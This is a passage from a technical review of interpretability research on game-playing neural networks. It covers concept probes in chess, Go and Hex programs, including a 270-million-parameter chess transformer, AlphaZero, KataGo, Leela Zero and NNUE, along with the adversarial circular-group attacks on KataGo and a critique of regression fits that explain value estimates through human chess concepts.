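Chess960 is chess with the back-rank pieces shuffled before the game, so memorised openings no longer help. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used it to test an 18-layer, 270-million-parameter transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations of moves. Without search, the network plays ordinary chess at about 2750 Elo, but it is closer to amateur level at Chess960.

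The researchers collected 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six strategic concepts, and had experts rated above 2200 label them. For ordinary chess, they took positions with the same six labels from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500. They tried three detection methods on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. The first looks for a concept vector **v** with few non-zero weights that gives positions with the concept a higher score **v**ᵀ**r** than positions without it, where **r** is a list of activations. The second is logistic regression, and the third is a small neural network that takes in the activations of all 79 tokens. Concept vectors did best, with these accuracies in per cent:

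| Concept | Ordinary chess | Trained on ordinary chess, tested on Chess960 | Both combined | Chess960 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawn | 83.3 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 74.2 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawn | 84.6 | 75.8 | 83.9 | 68.7 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 82.2 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 78.3 | 65.6 |
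| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 86.9 | 76.5 |

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. They describe the drop in probe accuracy from ordinary chess to Chess960 as 10–20%, but the accuracies they report fall by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three methods, with an average of 7.6. The samples are also small, with 40 positions that have a concept and 40 that don't, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 5 points. The drop is probably real because it occurs for every concept and method, but a probe fitted to ordinary positions may transfer badly whether or not the network relies on memorised patterns.

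They also found that probes were less accurate in deeper layers. Accuracy was 70–85% in layers 2 and 5 but typically 50–65% by layer 15, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers infer that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. However, they compared layers of a single network, whose late layers depend on the early ones. To show that stronger play makes concepts less human, they would have to compare stronger and weaker networks. In AlphaZero, most concepts became easier for probes to detect as the program improved.

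The early scores may also have a simpler cause. A diagram of Lomasov and colleagues' method shows that the network's input includes the best move as well as the position. Concept vectors and logistic regression use only the activations of the token for that move. If the best move in a position labelled "advancing the a, b or c pawn" is usually such an advance, a probe at layer 2 can predict the label from the move alone. By layer 15, the same token also has to carry information for the network's output, and the move may be harder to identify. The researchers report no baseline from the raw input or an untrained network, either of which would have tested this.

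Even if the early layers compute the concepts, the late drop is as ambiguous as the fading of AlphaZero's threat and imbalance scores. The network may have used and discarded the concepts, or recoded them. An experiment by Pálsson and Björnsson shows that recoding alone can produce such a drop. They trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. As the reconstruction became nearly perfect, linear probes on the 32 numbers got worse at detecting whether White had a queen. The numbers still contained that information, because the network rebuilt the board from them and a neural-network probe could detect the queen.

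Lomasov and colleagues' third method, also a neural network, lost accuracy with depth too. This drop doesn't rule out recoding, because the method was already the weakest on ordinary chess, at 57–67%, even though its input included the move token. The results show that simple probes predict these six labels less accurately in late layers, but not that the network has stopped representing them.

### The networks compared

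The best scores below are on different scales. AlphaZero's scores are r² values, and the percentages are plain accuracy. On the scale McGrath and colleagues use for yes/no concepts, an accuracy of 96.0% becomes 0.92 and 85.7% becomes 0.71, assuming half the positions have the concept.

| Network | Training signal | Concepts | Best probe result | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (McGrath and colleagues) | Self-play | Stockfish 8 terms and 116 others | r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score | Block 10 onwards |
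| Leela T30 (Hammersborg and Strümke) | Self-play | 8 yes/no concepts | Plotted only; similar to AlphaZero | Earlier blocks for pawn concepts |
| 4×5 and 6×6 networks (Hammersborg and Strümke) | Self-play | 4 yes/no concepts | Plotted only; check weak on 4×5 | Varies by concept |
| Stockfish 14.1 NNUE (Pálsson and Björnsson) | Engine evaluations | 13 Stockfish terms and simpler properties | Plotted only; winnable over four times its input score | After the first layer |
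| Stockfish 15.1 NNUE (Pálsson and Björnsson) | Engine evaluations | 6 yes/no concepts | Plotted only; highest for having the only queen | Second layer |
| Maia-2 (Jiao and colleagues) | Human moves | 172 yes/no concepts | 96.0% on average | First transformer block |
| 270-million-parameter transformer (Lomasov and colleagues) | Stockfish's evaluations of moves | 6 strategic labels | 85.7% on ordinary chess, 86.9% with Chess960 added | Layers 2–5 |

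## Concepts inside Go and Hex networks

Chess researchers could take their labels from Stockfish or write a short program for each concept. This is harder in Go because the pieces, called stones, are all alike, and a stone's value depends on the stones around it.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, usually because it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The opponent can't fill both at once, and a stone placed in one of them would have no liberties. At the end of the game, each player's score is the number of points they occupy or surround, which is their territory. The second player also gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points.

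A ladder is a chase across the board in which the attacker repeatedly leaves a group with one liberty and the defender extends it, so the stones form a staircase. When the staircase reaches the edge, the attacker captures the group. The group can escape if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands on the path.

### Labels from teachers' comments

Some Go terms, such as "shape" (how efficiently stones work together) and "sente" (roughly, having the initiative), are hard to define. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, considered it essentially impossible to write rules for many of these terms, so they used comments by volunteers at the Go Teaching Ladder, who reviewed weaker players' games move by move from 1994 to 2016. They collected 10,000 of these games, of which 9,524 were on full-sized boards,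 with 458,182 comments.

They labelled each position by whether its comment contained each of the 30 most common Go terms. For comparison, they did the same with 60 ordinary words. They also wrote rules that detect four patterns directly on the board: cuts, eyes, ladders and walls.

The comments are noisy labels because reviewers often mention things that never happened in the game and leave out eyes and capture threats that are obvious to both players. A probe trained on these labels therefore predicts what a reviewer would mention, which can differ from what is on the board.

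Tomlin and colleagues probed two policy networks. One learned to imitate players from 228,000 games and reached a good amateur level. The other was ELF OpenGo, a much stronger open-source program trained by self-play. Their score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the word above a random position whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the best scores over all layers for some of the terms:

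| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | Row of adjacent stones | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | Threat to capture next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
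| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | Require an immediate answer | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The probes predicted Go terms significantly better than ordinary words, and did better on the trained imitation network than on a random network of the same design. But the three highest scores belong to words that teachers use mostly in the opening, and a probe could do fairly well on "fuseki" just by estimating how many stones are on the board. Some ordinary words were also predictable. "Opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, probably because it tends to appear alongside certain Go terms.

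The average scores for the four patterns detected by rules were 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the words. The low score for "eye" is therefore probably due more to the comments than to the networks.

Probes predict the patterns best from early layers and the words in the comments best from later ones. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that the later layers encode high-level abstractions similar to those in the comments. Alternatively, the words may be easier to predict from later layers because teachers comment on good and bad moves, and these layers are closer to the output that scores moves.

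The scores of the two networks were strongly correlated across words (0.97). This might mean that imitation and self-play lead to similar concepts, but it would also happen if some words were harder to predict from any network. The probes predicted "ko" noticeably better from ELF OpenGo. The researchers suggest this may be because ELF OpenGo's input includes earlier positions, while the imitation network's input has only the current position and a separate plane for ko.

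### Ownership and score in KataGo

In KataGo, some human concepts are there by design. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gave the network an output that predicts, for every point on the board, which player will own it at the end of the game. The additional loss is

−w Σₗ Σₚ o(l, p) log ô(l, p)

where o(l, p) is 1 if player p ends up owning point l, 0 if the opponent does and 0.5 if they share it. The network's prediction is ô(l, p), and w is a constant divided by the number of points on the board. A further output gives a probability for each possible final score difference. One penalty rewards getting the difference exactly right, and another makes near misses cheaper than large errors.

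Wu added these outputs because the result of a game gives the network little information about what it got wrong. If a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't indicate which part of the board caused the loss. The ownership target does, since the error is largest in that corner. In training runs of about two days, removing the ownership and score targets lowered the network's rating from 1329 to 1139 Elo. With them, training to 1139 Elo was 1.65 times as fast.

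KataGo's input also contains human concepts. It marks stones with one, two or three liberties, stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, and areas that are provably safe. A probe may find these concepts in KataGo, but the network was given them and did not discover them from winning and losing.

There is some evidence that a Go network can learn to represent territory without training on results or scores. A reader's comment under a blog post about a different Go network describes an older, smaller one trained only to predict human moves. Its activations included a map that Go players would recognise as predicted territory. The evidence consists of pictures of activations rather than a measured probe score.

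The predicted score also affects how KataGo plays. Let x be the final score difference from one player's point of view. The search maximises the expected value of

U(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board, c sets the importance of the score, and x₀ is the score difference the network predicts before the search starts. Wu used c = 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 afterwards.

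If KataGo predicts a 20.5-point win on a 19×19 board and c = 0.4, winning by 30.5 points instead adds 0.4 × (2/π) × arctan(10/19), or about 0.12. A win and a loss differ by 2 in the first term, so the extra ten points add about as much as a six-percentage-point increase in winning probability. The arctangent flattens out, so the score term can never add more than 0.4, and winning still matters most.

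Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with a handicap. The term complicates the program's objective, because the value head still learns to predict wins and losses, but from games in which both sides also try to increase their score. Unlike AlphaZero, KataGo plays its training games to the end instead of resigning, so its targets don't depend on the accuracy of an earlier value estimate.

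### Splitting the value into stones

KataGo's win probability is a single number, and the ownership map doesn't show which arrangements of stones produce it. Researchers have tried to identify these arrangements by changing the board and recording the network's output. In an early attempt, *Explaining AlphaGo*, Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019) looked for the stones that work together with the latest move in ELF OpenGo. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) measured how groups of stones combine in KataGo in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*.

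They convert the probability p that White wins into a score, v = log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero in an even position. They then choose ten stones, five of each colour, and leave the rest of the board unchanged. Removing the ten stones in every possible combination gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 boards, and the network evaluates each one. The interaction within a set of stones S is

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

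where v(T) is the score when only the stones in T remain out of the ten. For two stones, this is v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither). It is positive if the two stones help White more together than their separate effects would suggest. This is an AND interaction, because it disappears when any of its stones does. Zhou and colleagues also allow OR interactions, which remain as long as at least one stone in the set is present. They divide the score between the two types in the way that leaves as few large interactions as possible.

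To compare shapes, the researchers calculate an attribution for a set of stones T by adding up all the interactions that contain T, each multiplied by the share of its stones that belong to T. In one game, stones 1, 3 and 8 had a higher attribution for White than stones 1, 2, 3 and 8. The professional players working with the researchers agreed, because they considered stone 2 a wasted move with the other three in place.

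Other results puzzled the professionals or conflicted with their understanding. In another game, stones 1, 2, 3 and 4 had an attribution of 1.34, while stones 1, 2, 3 and 9 had one of −1.71. In an even position, adding the first value to the score would raise White's winning probability to 79%, and adding the second would lower it to 15%. Such a case might reflect a shape that humans haven't understood, or it might be an artifact of the method.

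There are two reasons to doubt the method. First, the interactions always add up to the network's output, whatever the function, so the close match is no evidence that the network computes them. The small number of large interactions is more informative, but it is partly because the researchers chose the division that produces it. Second, removing stones creates boards that don't occur in real games, such as one where White has five more stones than Black. Zhou and colleagues found that the score behaves differently on unbalanced boards and subtracted an average correction, but this doesn't make the boards realistic. The professionals were also co-authors, and they interpreted the attributions after seeing them.

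### How Leela Zero reads ladders

Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, looked for a single concept, the ladder, inside Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero. Du chose this network because its input contains only the stones and whose turn it is, whereas KataGo's input already marks ladders. The largest Leela Zero network has 40 residual blocks, each with 256 channels, and a channel holds one number for every point on the board.

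Du built 50 pairs of boards where Black could continue a ladder, with a ladder breaker on only one board in each pair. Based on average log probabilities, the policy head gave the continuing move a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one, so the network distinguishes the two cases without search.

To find out where, Du copied activations from the run with the breaker into the run without it. The effect of a copy is

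(log P_copied − log P_no breaker) / (log P_breaker − log P_no breaker)

where P is the probability of continuing the ladder. It is 0 if the copy changes nothing and 100% if it makes the network respond as though the breaker were there. Copying channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%. These are only 1,805 numbers. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

Information can travel at most two points per block in this network, so in one example the breaker can't affect the ladder move until at least four blocks have processed the board. Channel 118 differs sharply between the two boards by about that stage, so the network detects the breaker almost as early as its design allows. The later computation is spread over much of the network, and Du didn't find a small set of components that explains it.

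Channel 118 carries information that matters if there is a ladder, but Du showed that it does not detect the ladder itself. When she moved one black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy output changed completely but the channel stayed almost the same. Some other part of the network must therefore recognise the ladder. A probe for "this ladder works", trained only on boards with ladders, might have scored well on this channel and wrongly suggested that it detects ladders.

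The channel also covers only one of the four directions a ladder can take, and the other three seem to have similar channels. The network was much worse at judging ladders that started out shorter or longer than the two lengths Du used, which suggests that it hasn't learned a general rule. She attributes the poor results on long ladders to their rarity in training, since good players seldom play a ladder out.

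These results concern the policy head. Du examined the value head's weights and found that the head draws evidence for and against the current player from two sets of points, arranged like the black and white squares of a chessboard. She has no explanation for this pattern, and it has no obvious counterpart in how people think about Go. A value head that uses a familiar concept may therefore still store it in a very unfamiliar way.

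### Using a concept and encoding it in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested whether an AlphaZero-style Hex program represents concepts internally and whether it uses them in play. They tested both because a probe can find a concept that the network never uses, and a player can make the right move without having the concept. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board, which was 9×9 in this study. Black tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and White the left edge to the right. Hex has no captures or draws.

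Hex players learn standard patterns. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces that aren't adjacent but have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. Lovering and colleagues chose nine such concepts. Two concern moves to avoid. A dead cell can't affect the result, whichever player fills it, and a captured cell is one that a player can make dead.

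For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, placing the pattern on some and scattering its pieces on others. They trained linear probes on every layer of the network. As a control similar to Hewitt and Liang's, they also trained probes on boards whose cells they had rearranged in one fixed way, which made the patterns meaningless in Hex.

The researchers also built 100 boards per concept to test the program's behaviour. On a bridge board, the opponent fills one of the two cells and the program loses unless it fills the other. The boards for dead and captured cells test whether the program avoids filling those cells as it continues playing against itself.

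By the end of training, the program passed the tests for all the concepts that help to connect pieces. It did worse on dead cells and still made useless moves in 25% of the tests. The probes also detected dead and captured cells less well than most other concepts. Lovering and colleagues suggest that nothing discourages the program from wasting a move if it doesn't change the result. Human players consider such a move a mistake, but training rewards only winning, and a player who is far ahead can waste a move and still win.

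The program began to do better on the behavioural tests about halfway through training, and the probes began to improve only later. The full program with tree search also passed the behavioural tests earlier than the policy head did by itself. The researchers conclude that the search finds a concept first, and the network then learns it by training to imitate the search.

This order makes sense given how AlphaZero trains, but the evidence for it is indirect. All the behavioural tests are set near the end of the game, where the search can reach a win or loss and choose correctly without the concept. The comparison also depends on the threshold for improvement, a rise of 5% over the starting level, which may be easier to reach in one kind of test than in the other. The policy head also began to score the right move well above average before it ranked that move first. Lovering and colleagues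 acknowledge that they didn't test whether failing to recognise a concept on a board causes the program to misplay that board.

Probes detected the same pattern best in the last layers when completing it would win the game immediately, and in the middle layers when it was only useful in the long run. The researchers offer two explanations: recognizing a pattern that wins immediately requires checking its connections to the edges, which may take more layers, and such a pattern also bears directly on the next move.

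The network's first layer has no built-in information about which cells are neighbours. It learned this from playing, and by the 15th of 20 saved versions its weights matched the true layout almost exactly. The layout began to appear at about the same time as the patterns, after the program had started to improve on the behavioural tests.

### The circular groups that KataGo misjudges

The Hex program's wasted moves do it little harm, but KataGo loses games because of a gap in one of the central concepts of Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat fixed copies of KataGo. The most successful ones win by capturing a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to save. The opponents don't play well in general, and they lose to amateurs.

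More search helps only partly. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat any human, it lost 72% of the games. The averaging that Silver and colleagues rely on cancels errors only if some estimates are too high and others too low. If the network overrates the ring in nearly every position the search reaches, the average will be too high as well.

KataGo's substitute for the concept of a living group must match the real concept in almost all ordinary positions, because the program couldn't play at a superhuman level otherwise. The two differ for rings of stones, which are rare in self-play. A probe for living groups would probably score very well on positions from normal games, and the score wouldn't reveal this difference. Training the network on ownership targets, which teach it which stones survive, didn't prevent the difference.

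In a comment under Du's post, the same reader hypothesizes that a network may judge a group by passing partial counts of its eyes from stone to stone. In a ring, a count could travel all the way round and add to itself, so the network would overcount the eyes. In training, groups with two or more eyes almost always live, whatever surrounds them, so the network would predict with high confidence that the ring is alive. This hypothesis is consistent with several independently trained programs making the same mistake, but the shared mistake alone doesn't identify the mechanism.

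KataGo's developer has tried to correct the problem. Since December 2022, a small share of the self-play games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, has started from positions with circular groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the resulting networks. They also retrained a 2022 network themselves in nine rounds, each time against a newly trained opponent. The retrained networks defended well against the opponents they had trained on, but new opponents could still beat them with other circular groups:

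| KataGo network | Positions searched per move | Games lost to a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any correction | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| 2022 network after nine rounds of retraining | 65,536 | 42% |

The weakness remained in May 2024, even with sixteen times as much search as in the earlier tests. The percentages don't measure a trend, because each row involves a different opponent.

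Humans see only a slight difference between the new circular groups and the old ones, and find them about equally easy to defend. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily. The games support the slightly weaker conclusion that the networks don't use such a feature reliably, since they might encode the ring without it affecting the value or the move.

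The researchers also tested whether convolutions caused the vulnerability by training a transformer to play Go at professional strength. It lost to the same kind of attack, so the network's design is a less likely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its mistake. The result is still consistent with the double-counting hypothesis, since a transformer could also learn to add up eyes from one stone to the next.

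## How much of the value estimate human concepts explain

A probe measures how well a network's activations predict a concept, not how well the concept predicts the network's value estimate. A concept can be easy to read from the activations and still explain little of the value. For example, a probe can read Stockfish 8's imbalance score from AlphaZero's early blocks, but the score hardly helps to predict the value. Stockfish 8's threats score is harder to read but does help to predict it.

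Researchers can study how concepts relate to the value estimate without using the network's activations. They calculate the concepts from the board, record the value head's output for the same positions, and look for a formula that predicts the output from the concepts. Even a perfect fit wouldn't show how the network calculates the value, because the network could get the same numbers in a different way.

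### AlphaZero's value as a weighted sum

The formula that McGrath and colleagues fitted is

v̂ = tanh(**w**ᵀ**c** + b)

where **c** is a list of concept scores for a position, **w** has one weight for each concept, and b is a constant. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and it is also the last step in the value head itself. It has a convenient interpretation. The expected score is (1 + v)/2, and the odds are this score divided by the opponent's. Adding 1 to the sum inside tanh multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. An extra pawn multiplies the odds by the same factor in every position, so it changes the value a lot when the game is even and very little when one side is already a queen ahead.

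The researchers fitted the weights separately for each saved network, on 100,000 positions from human games. They minimised the average absolute error, |v̂ − v|, because squared error systematically gave piece weights that were too low. Unfinished exchanges may be the reason. For example, if one side is a queen behind in a group of positions, the queen might be really lost in 80% of them, with v at −0.95, and about to be won back in the other 20%, with v at 0. Squared error is smallest when the formula predicts the average, −0.76, and absolute error when it predicts the median, −0.95. Before tanh is applied, these values are −1.00 and −1.83, so squared error would reduce the queen's weight by almost half. But in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson tried both on Stockfish's evaluations, and squared error gave only slightly lower piece values.

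McGrath and colleagues first fitted a formula to AlphaZero's value estimates using only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, in positions where at least one of these differed. After 128,000 training steps, the weights divided by the pawn's weight were close to the textbook piece values. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had fitted a similar formula to the results of AlphaZero's games and obtained 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. They warn against treating these numbers as a gold standard, because AlphaZero's games are less varied than human games and last longer.

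Dividing the piece weights by the pawn's weight hides how much material affects the value estimate. Weights of 0.05 for a pawn and 0.45 for a queen have the same ratio as weights of 0.5 and 4.5. But an extra pawn in an even position raises the value to 0.05 with the smaller weights and to 0.46 with the larger ones. The textbook ratios can therefore appear whether the value head depends heavily on material or hardly at all.

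In a second fit, the researchers used six of Stockfish 8's terms, each divided by its standard deviation so that the weights are on a common scale. The 2021 paper and the version that McGrath and colleagues published in a journal in 2022 describe the results somewhat differently:

| Concept | 2021 paper | 2022 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Material | In use from 16,000 steps | Differs from zero by 2,000 steps |
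| King safety, threats, mobility | In use from 32,000 steps | Differ from zero only after 8,000 steps, and rise substantially from 32,000 |
| Space | Low weight, appears late | Differs from zero by 2,000 steps |
| Imbalance | Small negative weight | Minimal weight at 32,000 steps, then about zero |

The later version covers three training runs and tests whether each weight differs significantly from zero. A weight can be significantly different from zero long before it is large enough to matter, which would explain why the two versions describe space differently. In both versions, material becomes important first, and the more complex terms become important at around 32,000 steps, when probes also begin to predict many concepts well.

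### One position worked by hand

To see how the formula works, take the piece values of Tomašev and colleagues and suppose that a pawn has a weight of 0.2 and that b is zero. A bishop then has a weight of 0.666 and a rook 1.126. The player to move has given up a rook for a bishop and a pawn. The sum is

0.2 + 0.666 − 1.126 = −0.26

and tanh(−0.26) is −0.25, an expected score of 37%.

Now suppose that the opponent's king is exposed and the player's pieces are active. The formula with six terms can include these advantages. The scores and weights below are invented, and each score is in standard deviations from the player's point of view:

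| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | −0.5 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| King safety | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Mobility | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Threats | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Space | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imbalance | −1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The contributions add up to 0.34, and tanh(0.34) is 0.33, which corresponds to an expected score of 66%. If the value head outputs 0.45, the estimate from the piece count is off by 0.70 and the estimate from the six terms is off by 0.12.

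The weights would have to be reliable to justify reading the last column as an explanation of the value, with king safety making up for the lost material.

### Why the weights can mislead

Many chess concepts overlap. Stockfish's mobility and space scores, for example, both depend on how many squares a side's pieces can use. Suppose two concepts, x₁ and x₂, each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and a formula predicts a value equal to x₁. Now replace x₁ with the average of the two. The prediction changes by (x₁ − x₂)/2, which has a variance of

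(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9)/4 = 0.05

The weight of x₁ has fallen from 1 to 0.5 and the weight of x₂ has risen from 0 to 0.5, but the new prediction differs from the old one by only 5% of the variance. Two formulas can therefore fit almost equally well and lead to opposite conclusions about whether x₂ matters.

With 100,000 positions, random sampling would shift such weights by only about 0.01. The larger problem is that the labels don't exactly match what the network computes. Suppose the value depends on the network's own version of king safety, which has a correlation of 0.80 with one Stockfish term and 0.75 with another, and that the two terms again have a correlation of 0.9. The best weights are

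w₁ = (0.80 − 0.9 × 0.75)/(1 − 0.9²) = 0.66

w₂ = (0.75 − 0.9 × 0.80)/(1 − 0.9²) = 0.16

The first term appears four times as important because it predicts the value slightly better. If the second term's correlation with the value were 0.70 instead of 0.75, its weight would be −0.11, even though the value would still tend to be higher when that term is higher.

Overlap between concepts could explain the small negative weight on imbalance, since imbalance depends on piece counts just as material does. The weight is therefore not evidence that AlphaZero undervalues a pair of bishops. The confidence intervals in the 2022 version don't rule out this explanation. They show that the weights stay similar over several training runs, but the overlap would distort the weights in every run.

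When Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a weighted sum of simpler concepts to NNUE's output, they left out material and imbalance because these would have duplicated the piece counts and the bishop pair. Other things being equal, a side's evaluation rose when it had the bishop pair, control of an open file or connected rooks, or when its opponent had doubled pawns.

In their results, the term "winnable" has a smaller weight in the fit to NNUE than in the hand-written formula. But it is more important for NNUE as measured by its Shapley value, the average r² it adds.

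Shapley values are less sensitive to overlap between concepts than weights are. In the example with x₁ and x₂, where the value is exactly x₁, x₁ alone has an r² of 1 and x₂ alone has an r² of 0.81. Averaging over both orders gives x₁ a share of 0.595 and x₂ a share of 0.405. If the value is instead the average of the two concepts, each share is 0.5, so the shares change much less than the weights. However, x₂ gets about 40% of the credit in the first case even though the value doesn't depend on it. A Shapley value measures how useful a concept is for predicting the network's value estimate, and a concept can be useful for this even if the network never uses it.

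### What explained variance means

The r² of the whole formula doesn't depend on how the explained variance is divided among overlapping concepts, and it would show most directly how much of AlphaZero's value these concepts explain. McGrath and colleagues set aside 30,000 positions for testing the formula but published only the weights. They don't give the r² in the 2021 paper, its appendices or the main text of the 2022 version, so the six terms could account for 30% of the variance or 90%.

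A trained network always gives the same value for the same input, so when a formula based on human concepts fails to predict that value exactly, the error can't be due to chance. It must come from some other property of the input or from a more complicated function of the same concepts.

Two games from the same position can end differently, so even a perfect value head would leave some of the variance in results unexplained. If a position leads to 50% wins, 30% draws and 20% losses, scored as 1, 0 and −1, that unexplained variance is 0.61. An r² for predicting results, as in the fit by Tomašev and colleagues, would therefore normally be lower than an r² for predicting the value head's output.

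The r² also depends on which positions the researchers choose. Suppose the value is the sum of a part due to material and an independent part with a variance of 0.04. In a sample where large material leads are common, the material part might have a variance of 0.16, so material explains 80% of the total variance. In a sample of mostly even positions, the material part might have a variance of only 0.01, so material explains 20% for the same network. McGrath and colleagues used only positions with unequal piece counts, which probably made material look more important than it is in a typical position.

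A formula with a high r² can also be poor at predicting which move is better. Many of the moves a program chooses between lead to the same material balance, so the choice depends on smaller differences in value. The formula could explain 90% of the variance over all positions and still miss most of these differences.

### Figures from NNUE and other substitutes

The closest published figure to the missing r² is the one for NNUE from Pálsson and Björnsson, which is either under 0.5 or about 0.75. Neither number applies directly to AlphaZero, which learned from game results instead of engine evaluations. AlphaZero's value also stays between −1 and 1, while Stockfish's evaluation can run to many pawns, so very one-sided positions have more influence on its r².

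A more practical way to test a readable formula is to let it play in place of the network. Stockfish's neural network was 250 Elo points stronger than its hand-written formula, which corresponds to an expected score of about 81% for the engine with the network. The differences between the two evaluations therefore reflect a good deal of real chess knowledge.

Newer methods explain one position at a time. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) divides an engine's evaluation among the pieces on the board by removing pieces, recording how the evaluation changes, and using Shapley values to give each piece a share. As with the interactions between stones in KataGo, the shares add up by construction, so they don't show that the engine evaluates positions piece by piece. They also can't be tested on new positions, as a formula with fixed weights can.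 The formula's r² is informative because the formula could fail that test.

Krishnan and Martens (2026), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, adapted patterns from a system that learns logical rules from examples. They found a set of readable tactics that suggests moves at about the level of a human beginner. These tactics do the job of the policy head rather than the value head, and they are much weaker than the networks they would have to explain.

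### What the formula may be missing

A weighted sum treats each concept separately, but a concept's importance can depend on the rest of the position. Pálsson and Björnsson found that pawns became more valuable relative to the other pieces as the game went on, both in NNUE and in the hand-written evaluation. A formula with one weight per piece has to average each piece's value over the whole game.

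Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, measured how much a piece's worth depends on its surroundings. They define the value of a piece x in a position P as

vₓ = E(P) − E(P without x)

where E is the evaluation by Stockfish 17 after a search to depth 20. From 7,656 games between grandmasters, they calculated about 12 million such values. They then trained small neural networks to predict the values from only the type, colour and square of the piece. The best of these had an average error of 78 hundredths of a pawn. When the researchers added a 512-number summary of the whole board, the error fell to 65.

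One example compares two positions with a black bishop on the same square. In the first, pawns block the bishop, and in the second, it takes part in an attack. The network that took the rest of the board into account valued the blocked bishop at 4.5 pawns and the attacking bishop at 9.5. The network without this information valued both at 5.4.

The 16% improvement shows that context matters, but it doesn't measure how much. The summary came from a network trained to reconstruct the board, so it may have left out relationships that matter for the evaluation. The remaining error is also hard to interpret because Stockfish's search found tactics that the small networks may have missed. And removing a piece creates a position that might never occur in a game.

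In Go, Zhou and colleagues found that 80–85% of the possible interactions between ten stones had a negligible effect on KataGo's output, but most of the interactions that did matter involved many stones. The researchers consider such interactions specific to one game, unlike simple shapes, which recur in many. If they are right, adding a few common pairs of concepts to a weighted sum would capture only part of what the sum misses.

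Tactics are another likely source of error, since the value head may already account for a recapture or a fork that the material score leaves out. Stockfish's threats score might correct part of this error, but it would rarely match it exactly.

The list of concepts may also be too short. The six terms that McGrath and colleagues chose leave out Stockfish's score for passed pawns, which are pawns that no enemy pawn can stop. In NNUE, this score accounted for the third-largest share of the explained variance. Part of the unexplained variance in AlphaZero's value estimate could therefore come from passed pawns, a concept every club player knows. Humans may not have some of the other missing concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* tries to find concepts of this kind.

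Finally, the labels may be too crude. Stockfish 8's king-safety score combines the number and type of pieces attacking squares near the king with a few other details, such as pawn shelter. It was a good approximation for a 2016 engine, but AlphaZero may estimate the same danger more accurately. If AlphaZero's measure of king safety has a correlation of 0.7 with Stockfish's, the label can explain at most 49% of the variance in AlphaZero's measure. The rest would count as unexplained even if king safety, properly measured, accounted for all of it. Researchers have had little reason to change labels since Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written evaluation, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) still takes its chess concepts from Stockfish 8.

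### Telling the causes apart

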